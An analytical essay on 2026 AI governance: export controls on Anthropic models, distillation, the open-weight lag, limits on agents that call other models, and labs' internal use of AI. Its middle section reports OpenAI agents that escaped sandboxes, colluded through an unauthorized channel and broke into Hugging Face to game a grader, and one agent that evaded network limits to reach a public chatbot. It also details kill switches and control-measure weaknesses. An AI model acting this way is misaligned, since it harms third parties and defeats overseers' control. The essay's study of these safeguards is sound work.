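Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, privately tell a single company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The second is the export regulations, which let BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries.

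The military-intelligence rule names particular countries, but the order applied to foreigners from every country, which Mayer Brown considers unprecedented. *The Anthropic episode*, an analysis by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, suggests that the broad scope was probably a by-product of using export control, the only legal tool immediately available, rather than an attempt to cut off Europe.

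A more basic difficulty is that using an API doesn't obviously export anything. The model's weights stay on the provider's servers, and the customer receives only text. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

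The regulations treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using Fable counts as a release, since BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not enough. Commerce could argue that distillation makes access equivalent to release, because a foreign laboratory can train its own model on Fable's answers. The essay counters that the rules exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from this kind of export, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the program's source code from it.

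The comparison weakens the government's argument, though it isn't exact. Someone who distills a model doesn't recover the original weights, so they get less of the technology than someone who reconstructs source code, but they may still get the ability the government was worried about.

Rozenshtein says an individual answer might be controlled technology if it contained information needed to build something already under export control, such as software for cyberattacks. This would support blocking exploit code, but would hardly justify barring a Canadian from using Fable to format a spreadsheet. To defend such a ban, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones.

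No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from the firm that represented Legion, notes that the company dropped the case once access returned. The government can therefore cut off a model quickly, but whether this is legal is uncertain. The process also involves few checks. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and didn't need to.

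### How access came back

Lutnick relaxed the order in a letter of June 26. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the letter allowed the organizations on an attached list to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The controls on Fable 5 remained, so for four days Anthropic's foreign engineers could lawfully use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, which had more safeguards.

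On the same day, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI objected that such a process should not "become the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Mythos Preview had also been released only to chosen partners, but this time the company hadn't proposed the restriction itself.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring general access to Fable 5 on July 1. Reuters saw the letter and reported that the controls were gone, though S&P Global calls this a partial reversal. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organizations, as it had been before the order.

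*US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) describes the terms. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to require a license again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

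Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. It admits that the classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. If the company is right that much weaker models could do the same things, the classifier made the model somewhat less useful to ordinary programmers and added very little protection. The commitments on early testing and sharing information may matter more, because they apply to models that Anthropic has not yet released.

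### Speed and cost

The order confirmed part of the 2023 commenter's argument about the API as a stop button, because it showed that a provider can withdraw a model worldwide in an evening. An agent calling Fable 5 that Friday would have lost access at its next request, wherever its scaffold was running. The order also supported the reply that a provider unable to single out the right users would have to cut off everyone. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and almost none of them had any connection to foreign military intelligence.

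Customers had trouble finding out where they were using the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to check internal tools, sales platforms and autonomous agents, which might be sending requests to Fable 5 without an employee choosing it. A company that gave foreign staff access to such a tool might also be exporting the model indirectly. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* pointed out that global firms might end up granting staff access by citizenship instead of job.

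Some customers depended heavily on the model after only three days. Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* reports Legion's claim that each day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive. As a plaintiff, Legion has an obvious reason to describe the damage that way, and Opus 4.8 was still on sale. But a company whose product works only with the better model can't simply switch to the older one.

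The order also took tools away from people defending against cyberattacks. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift it. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, argues that the order hurt defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. Rozenshtein adds that barring foreign employees might have excluded some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the jailbreak.

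If a provider knew that a self-improving agent was running on its model and causing harm, shutting the model off for everyone for an evening might be acceptable. Keeping it off for weeks would be much more disruptive, and the agent's owner could use that time to move the scaffold to another company's model.

### Terms of service, ownership and identity checks

Providers have milder restrictions that always apply. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. Anthropic's terms include a similar ban as part of a wider one on competing products and services. Neither company bans customers from improving the scaffold around its model, which is most agent developers' job. The terms therefore target model improvement by rivals, for commercial reasons as much as any other.

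Both companies also sell only in listed countries, which do not include China or Russia. A rule based on location alone would let a Chinese company buy access through a foreign subsidiary. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore extended its ban to any organization more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in an unsupported region. Its reasons included the risk that such companies would have to share data with their governments or would use distillation to advance their own models.

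Anthropic's ownership rule and the June order differ a good deal in whom they exclude.

| User | Anthropic's country and ownership rules | The June order |
|---|---|---|
| A British bank in London | Allowed | Barred |
| A Delaware company wholly owned by a Beijing firm | Barred | Allowed, except for its foreign staff |
| A Chinese engineer without permanent residency at an American company in California | Allowed | Barred |

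If the danger is a rival laboratory copying the model, ownership is a more relevant test than nationality, because a parent company decides what its subsidiaries do with the model's answers. A nationality test would exclude a foreign engineer in California, even though the engineer's employer controls the work, and would miss the American staff of a Delaware company owned by a rival.

To check any of this, a provider must know who the customer is. In April 2025 OpenAI introduced verification for organizations that want to use its most advanced models through the API. Someone at the organization submits a government ID, which can verify only one organization every 90 days. This partly achieves the aim of the 2023 forum post's proposal for one key per person. In February 2026 OpenAI also began offering fuller help with cybersecurity to professionals who verify their identity.

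These checks wouldn't have let Anthropic comply with the June order selectively. An American driving license identifies its holder but doesn't prove citizenship. A single verified account may also serve a company with thousands of employees or an app with millions of users, and the provider would have to rely on the customer to check each of them. Identity checks are more useful for stopping a banned customer from opening another account, since that requires a new document.

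### Distillation

In its simplest form, distillation needs only a collection of questions and the answers that a stronger model gave. If $x_i$ is a question and $y_i$ the answer, the developer adjusts the new model's parameters $\theta$ to minimize

$$-\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i),$$

which makes the new model more likely to produce those answers itself. The developer never sees the stronger model's weights. For a provider, this means that selling answers always gives away some of the model's ability, and the question is how much.

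In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms and regional limits. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was still distilling American models.

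The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, too few to stand out by volume alone. These figures come from Anthropic, which has competitive and political reasons to publicize them but is also the only party that can see the traffic.

The benefit of the copying is harder to estimate. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), a figure chosen only for illustration, the exchanges would total 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its 2024 model V3 on 14.8 trillion, more than 460 times as many. The exchanges therefore could not have replaced pretraining, but they could have been valuable in the later stages, when developers use far fewer but better examples to teach a model to reason and use tools. There, 150,000 well-chosen exchanges might help more than several million ordinary ones, so the totals don't show which company gained most.

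### The open-weight lag

The main objection to excluding anyone from a model is that they can use an open-weight one instead. Thomas and colleagues quote Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, who asked after the June order how the administration would deal with equally dangerous Chinese models that had fewer guardrails. In Anthropic's own tests, a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Its developer, Moonshot, publishes the weights of its Kimi models.

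The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models could do roughly what the best closed models could do about four months earlier. For cyber tasks, the UK AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months.

How much that matters depends on how fast the best models are improving. One common measure is the length of task a model can complete, counted as the time a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every $D$ months and the open models are $L$ months behind, a user of open models can complete tasks of

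$$2^{-L/D}$$

times the length that a user of closed models can. Suppose the length doubles every four months. With a lag of four months the fraction is one half, so when the best closed model can handle a task of eight hours, the best open one can handle four.

| Lag | Length doubles every 4 months | Length doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 71% | 82% |
| 4 months | 50% | 67% |
| 7 months | 30% | 50% |
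| 12 months | 12.5% | 30% |

Being limited to jobs half as long is a handicap, but it doesn't necessarily halve a user's productivity. Someone with an eight-hour job may be able to split it in two and check the first half before starting the second, and someone whose jobs take an hour loses little. The gap in hours widens as models improve, even if the lag in months stays the same. Four months after the example above, the closed model can handle 16-hour jobs, while the open one can handle the eight-hour jobs that the closed model could handle at the start.

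This limits what a provider gains by withholding a model. If it withholds the model for a year and an open one matches it after four months, the last eight months achieve little. Anthropic kept Mythos-class models from the public for only two months, well within Epoch's estimate. Fable 5's classifiers then continued to restrict its cyber abilities. If the AI Security Institute's range held for Mythos Preview, an open model would have matched its cyber abilities between early August and early November 2026. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first two months, so even a delay that short was valuable for cybersecurity.

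A delay is less obviously useful against self-improvement. Defenders need to fix a vulnerability only once, but a group working on a self-improving agent can start four months later. As with a cap on calls, the delay helps only if somebody acts during it.

The lag also varies by task, which an average doesn't show. Developers of open models may optimize for the same public tests that researchers use to measure the lag, and if so, the gap on unfamiliar work would be larger than estimated. But a good scaffold can make up for part of the gap, as it did on programming tests for the self-rewriting agents that used open models. An excluded user also needs hardware, though cloud providers will run an open model for anyone who pays.

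Excluding a suspicious customer slows them down by a few months, but once they move to an open model, the provider also can no longer see their requests. If the customer is only experimenting with agents, it may be safer to keep them and monitor the account. Monitoring is not enough against a laboratory that wants millions of answers to train on, because the laboratory would still get them.

The lag may itself depend on access, which is the best reply to the objection. If open developers train on answers from closed models, they keep up partly because providers sell to them or fail to keep them out. Suppose the lag would be eight months without those answers, instead of four. With the length of tasks doubling every four months, the excluded user would be limited to tasks a quarter as long as those frontier models can do, instead of half as long. Restrictions on distillation would then slow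 down everyone who relies on open models, including people who have never had an account with Anthropic or OpenAI.

The eight-month figure is invented, and the true one is hard to determine because nobody can observe how good Kimi or DeepSeek models would have been without help from closed models. Chinese laboratories have skilled researchers and publish their own methods, so the lag would surely not grow without limit. Providers would also have to enforce their restrictions much better than they had by February 2026. Bans on sales to China had been in place for years by then, yet Anthropic still counted 16 million exchanges. Answers that a laboratory has already collected also remain useful after its accounts are closed.

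## OpenAI's 2026 pauses and limits on agents that call other models

Every restriction described so far applies to a person or company that wants to use a model. A developer can also restrict the agent itself, letting it work but blocking it from calling other models or starting more agents. This would hinder self-improvement by making it harder for the agent to test changes to its scaffold. The agent can rewrite the scaffold with only a text editor, but it has to run the new version to learn whether it is better, and the new version needs a model to call.

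Such limits are hard to maintain. In 2026, OpenAI's agents twice got past restrictions on what they could contact, and each time the company paused part of its training. In both cases the agents were looking for answers to tasks OpenAI had set them, rather than trying to improve themselves.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet, and most were meant to work alone. Both limits failed, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents began leaving messages for one another in May, and in July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents used the unauthorized message channel and about 700 took part in the break-in, according to totals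 from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

The agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed came from those 198. Most agents already had the right answer, but they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. Many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face, which did not improve their scores.

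OpenAI lets some agents delegate work to others during training, and it believes this led to the unauthorized communication. Agents that had learned to cooperate through an approved tool found other ways to cooperate when they didn't have it. The agents were also too willing to take orders. One hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part.

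OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on July 20. As it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that let them execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, which has a model practise tasks and favors whatever earns a high score, on the latest models it planned to release. Smaller runs continued, but the largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

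### The call to an outside chatbot

On September 20, an agent in a training run was trying to identify the author of a blog post from clues and fragments of text. OpenAI had given it a stored copy of the web to search, but it got past the network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case, the argument that the run was safe, had relied on the assumptions that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

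Monitoring did detect this incident. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that an alert came about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run did not stop for about two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) blames the delay on a failed kill switch.

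In August, OpenAI had told staff to pause an activity if they received one of the most serious alerts and couldn't establish within 30 minutes that it was false. If the September alert was in that category, staff missed the deadline by more than an hour and a half. OpenAI later found similar cases that its monitors had rated as less serious than they were. In some, the monitors had treated an agent's failure to find the information it was looking for as a sign that it had never got out.

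OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model to produce output. Micah Carroll, the company's RSI Preparedness Lead, described a wider halt, writing that all inference for those models had stopped, with or without tools (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*). OpenAI said it would resume after confirming that it had closed the gap and after more red-teaming, which means trying to break into its own systems to find weaknesses. The company expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

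### How training resumed

OpenAI resumed work on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives OpenAI's figure of 11 days for the pause, counted from the incident. The company did not announce the wider pause until September 25, so that part may have lasted as little as six days.

| | After the July incident | After the September incident |
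|---|---|---|
| Stopped first | Frontier models in research clusters that could execute code or use internet-connected tools | The affected training run |
| Stopped next | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | All other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for the most capable models |
| Length | Two weeks for reinforcement learning | 11 days, by OpenAI's count |
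| Condition for resuming | Stronger isolation and monitoring for each kind of work | Confirmation that the gap was closed, and more red-teaming |
| Still restricted afterward | The largest planned training run | Internet access during frontier training |

OpenAI used teams of agents for the red-teaming. It had already cut most of the connections that could give a model internet access, keeping a few for purposes such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying that the agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services". OpenAI patched them and restarted frontier training with no internet access. It intends to keep access blocked until it considers its safeguards adequate, but did not say what test they would have to pass. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access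 for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that agents may now communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has authorized.

The pauses were limited in scope. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety criteria, but released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17. Anthropic, which also had trouble with its agents during tests, temporarily suspended some tests that gave its models internet access.

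### Limits a developer can set

To control what an agent calls, a developer can withhold credentials, restrict the network, limit how many generations of agents can descend from the first, cap spending, or require a person to approve each new agent. Each limit leaves different workarounds.

**Credentials.** A program usually needs a key to call a model through an API. The developer can keep the key in a separate program that makes the agent's own calls, so the agent never sees the key. The agent can then write a new scaffold but can't run it without a key. This works only if the agent can't find a key elsewhere. In July, OpenAI's agents found Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally made public, and Condon describes another case where agents found developer keys for US Department of Education data. A free chatbot may not require a key.

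After September, OpenAI restricted some of its agents' network requests to a short list of addresses. With such a list, an agent could, for example, download software from an approved site but not contact any model provider, including the free chatbot. The list wouldn't stop an agent that already had the weights of an open model and enough hardware to run it.

**Depth.** If each agent may start $b$ others, and the developer allows $d$ generations after the first agent, the maximum number of descendants is

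$$b + b^2 + \cdots + b^d = \frac{b(b^d-1)}{b-1}.$$

If each agent may start ten others, a single agent can have up to 1,110 descendants (10 + 100 + 1,000) with a depth limit of three, but only ten with a depth limit of one.

| Each agent may start | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 others | 5 | 30 | 155 |
| 10 others | 10 | 110 | 1,110 |
| 20 others | 20 | 420 | 8,420 |

If each agent may start ten others, to a depth of three generations, the first agent can have 1,110 descendants, 1,000 of them in the last generation. Cutting the depth to two removes those 1,000. Halving the number that each agent may start, from ten to five, removes 955.

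These totals are correct only if the limit on new agents applies over the agent's whole life. If it applies only to agents running at the same time, an agent with a depth limit of one can start ten, wait for them to finish and start ten more. If each task takes an hour, it can start 240 agents a day.

A depth limit also doesn't cap how many rounds of improvement an agent can go through. If an agent replaced the program that ran the Darwin Gödel Machine, it would start every other agent itself, so all of them would be at depth one, even one whose code had been through 20 rounds of editing. Preventing this kind of search requires a limit on the total number of agents or on what they can spend.

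The July incident exposed another weakness of limiting how many agents each agent can start. OpenAI itself had started the 1,200 agents for separate evaluations, and they pooled their work through the message board, so such a limit would have made no difference.

**Spending.** Suppose each agent costs $2 to run. The first agent and its 1,110 descendants would cost $2,222. A shared budget of $100 would stop them after 50 agents, whatever the depth limit. But if the developer gives each agent its own budget of $100, the same group could spend up to $111,100. A spending cap also counts only calls that the developer pays for, so it wouldn't limit calls to a free chatbot.

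If a person spends one minute approving each new agent, ten agents take ten minutes and 1,110 take 18 and a half hours. Few people would keep reading the requests carefully for that long. The approval also has to come through a channel that agents can't write to. One agent treated "GO" from another agent as authorization, although no person had given any.

A limit on self-improvement has to be somewhere the agent can't edit, such as the provider's servers or a separate program that controls the agent's machine. A model may ignore rules in its prompt, such as the ones in Codex about when to ask the user, and an agent with permission to edit the scaffold can remove a limit in the scaffold's code.

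### Control Room

OpenAI took this approach with Control Room, a system it announced on November 9 for its research computers. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works.

1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment, and the job's code requests an ID from Control Room. If the job involves agents, OpenAI requires an approved safety case for it.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the ID with its request.
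3. The software that runs the model asks Control Room whether the job still has permission.
4. If a monitoring system decides to stop the job, Control Room records this and refuses the job's later requests.

This is an API restriction inside the company, with the job ID working like a customer's key. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the job's own code may keep running after Control Room revokes its permission, but it gets nothing more from the model. Research code changes often and many teams write it, but all of it must reach models through the same few systems, so OpenAI put the check there. If Control Room breaks down, every request is refused.

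According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If 1,200 agents each called a model once a minute, they would make about 700 more calls in 35 seconds, compared with 180,000 in the two and a half hours OpenAI took to stop a run in September. But the 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. If staff took the full 30 minutes OpenAI's rule allows, the same agents would make another 36,000 calls before the decision.

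### The cost of forbidding calls

Agents now commonly call other models. OpenAI trains and sells systems in which several agents share a task, and the self-rewriting agents in the 2025 experiments learned to make an extra model call to choose between several attempts. A developer who banned such calls would give up some performance. OpenAI would also have lost a way to check its own security, because it used teams of agents to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes.

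Less drastic measures are also expensive. OpenAI said that its security work after July had been very costly and had delayed its research. It estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the inference being monitored. OpenAI evidently considered this worthwhile for its most capable models, but a small company whose agents fix bugs in shop websites might not.

A developer can make the restriction less disruptive by allowing only some calls. An agent might be allowed to call another model for help with its task but need permission to start a new agent with its own tools. This would preserve much of the safety benefit, because a model that only answers a question can't act on the answer. But the agent that made the call can still act on it, and may use it to improve its own scaffold.

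### Calls for a task and calls for self-improvement

The September incident shows that a call to another model may reveal little about an agent's purpose. The agent broke a rule by contacting the chatbot, but it did so to find out who wrote a blog post, which was the task OpenAI had given it.

The problem is harder when the work is programming. Suppose a model receives a function that sorts tasks by priority, a failing test, and an instruction to fix the function. This request could be identical in three different situations. The function might belong to a customer's project planner. It might belong to the agent's own task list, in which case the agent is improving its scaffold. Or a rewritten agent might be attempting a benchmark exercise so that its parent can find out whether it is any better.

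They differ in what happens to the answer, particularly whether it leads to a lasting change in the agent. A provider that sees only the request can't tell whether it does, but the developer who controls the agent's machine can see which files the agent changes. The developer can also make the scaffold's files read-only. The agent could still copy them to another folder and edit the copy, but it couldn't run the new version without an API key or a route to another model.

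Protecting the files also has a drawback, because some of the tools that agents like Live-SWE-Agent write for themselves help with the user's task. The developer could let an agent adapt to a difficult task by writing temporary tools, then delete them when the task ends, but this would also discard improvements that the user might have wanted to keep.

Control Room checks whether a job has permission to continue, which is much easier than working out what each call is for, so it doesn't solve this problem. A safety case may describe the job's overall purpose, but at a company that builds AI, that purpose will often be to make better AI.

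### Enforcement inside a company

OpenAI's limits failed even though it controlled the agents, the models, the computers and the network. An internal team had seen some of the unauthorized communication in late May. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant it was, and tests resumed after repairs that didn't solve the wider problem. OpenAI says that if its current monitoring had covered these tests, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

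OpenAI also says that its models are more than 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure in the same kind of test when they run with ChatGPT's normal scaffold and system prompt. So the July results probably exaggerate what a customer's agent would do. They are more representative of research inside a laboratory, where staff sometimes remove safeguards to find out what a model can do.

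After September, OpenAI added blocks at two independent levels, either of which should be enough to prevent the same kind of access. If each block failed once in 100 attempts and the failures were independent, both would fail together once in 10,000 attempts. The benefit would be much smaller if the blocks shared a weakness. For example, if one flaw let an agent through both blocks once in 500 attempts, they would fail together at least 20 times as often.

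OpenAI has also tried to make its assumptions easier to check. On September 28, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It admitted that such documents could not yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The September run already had a safety case that was wrong about the network, but a written argument at least lets reviewers see which assumption to test.

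Outsiders have been able to check only some of this. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI also has not published independent tests of Control Room or said how often it has stopped a job.

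## The laboratories' own use of their models

OpenAI's pauses were unusual because they restricted the company's own research. Most of the other restrictions of 2026 applied to customers, so Anthropic and OpenAI could still use their best models, including some they had not released, to help build new ones. The importance of this exception depends on how much the models speed up the work. Both companies have published figures on the speedup, and METR, the evaluation group that also examined the Hugging Face break-in, spent eleven weeks of 2026 trying to measure it inside Anthropic.

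### What the companies report

Anthropic reported that in May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that engineers merged into the company's shared codebase. This figure doesn't measure how much of the thinking Claude did, because code counts as Claude's even if an engineer decided what the program should do, rejected three drafts and checked the fourth.

Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain, because the measure counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, still argues from this figure that coding agents more than double a researcher's total output. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

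A simple model, with invented weights, shows what the argument depends on. Let research output be

$$R = C^{a}\,O^{1-a},$$

where $C$ is the amount of useful code, $O$ is everything else that goes into research, and $a$ is the weight of code. If $O$ stays the same and $C$ grows eightfold, output grows by a factor of $8^a$. With a weight of one third, output doubles. With a weight of one fifth, it grows by only about 50%. If half of the new code is padding, the real increase in code is fourfold, and a weight of one third gives a gain of about 60%.

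Other internal tests are closer to the work of building a model. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another test, each new model has to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Speeding up code suits an agent well because it can measure the result after every change, whereas there is no such quick test for choosing which model to train next. Tom's Hardware notes that nobody had audited these figures, which Anthropic published days after filing to go public.

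In September, Anthropic tried to measure research more directly. It reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude can count as leading work that a person supervises, so the 26% is not the share of research that runs without people. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the figure would be too high if they overestimated Claude's role.

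Benjamin Todd, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The February and August figures alone are consistent with a wide range of dates. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches 100% in early 2028. If the odds (the share Claude leads divided by the share it doesn't) keep growing by the same factor, the share passes 90% in February 2027. The share could also level off if the remaining work is harder to hand over.

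OpenAI announced on September 6 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this assessment on its own measurements, in which more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours required human intervention. People still set the priorities and direct the work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives OpenAI's next target as an AI researcher by March 2028.

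### Why staff estimates run so high

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than outsiders think likely. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, employees using the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain doesn't translate into an equal gain for the whole company.

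An earlier claim that Mythos Preview made staff four times as productive had met similar doubts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, the claim means Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI altogether if each technical employee could instead do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. The post calls this very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum essay written shortly before Mythos Preview was announced, estimated the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

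In May, METR (2026) published its own survey about AI tools and warned that people find it hard to answer complicated questions about quantities accurately. The same month, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's complaints included the size of Anthropic's staff survey and the framing of its questions.

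An employee could still honestly report a twelvefold gain while the company moved only twice as fast. Suppose Claude makes half of someone's work 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged. A job that used to take 100 hours now takes about 54, so the employee gets through about 1.85 times as much work. The reported figure of 12 would be accurate if the employee was thinking only of the half that Claude helps with. Writing code faster also doesn't shorten an experiment that needs a week on a cluster of chips.

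### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, mainly examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI.

METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and saw data that outsiders normally never see. According to thezvi, these data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing used in training, records of how efficient the company's algorithms had become, headcount, spending on agents, and internal documents about research that Claude had done by itself. Anthropic refused a small number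 of requests and kept some sensitive topics out of the interviews. Partway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities.

Much of the evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index of this kind combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch's version assumes that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is roughly

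$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores rise as models improve. Fitting all these numbers together makes it possible to compare models that took different tests. The method becomes less precise when models get nearly everything right. If $\alpha_b$ is 1, a model three units above the difficulty of a benchmark scores 95%, and one four units above scores 98%. A few unlucky answers can then hide a large difference in capability, and METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly close to this point.

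METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made about two years' worth of progress at its earlier rate in one year. The result varies with the method and the models included.

| Calculation | Recent rate compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, adding newer unreleased models | 1.9 times |
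| METR, under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, including every developer's models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |

The unreleased models matter more than the small change from 1.7 to 1.9 suggests. Thezvi points out that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in pace. For example, if an index normally rises by one point a month and one unusually good model adds eight points at once, the index rises by 20 points that year instead of 12. That looks like an acceleration of 1.67 times, though the ordinary monthly rate hasn't changed. A run of stronger models after the jump makes that explanation less likely. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October, which it called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 in its dealings with METR, but outsiders can't test them.

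The figure of 1.4 is harder to dismiss. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its recent progress look faster than it was, or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Only the first explanation would mean that the estimate of about two is too high.

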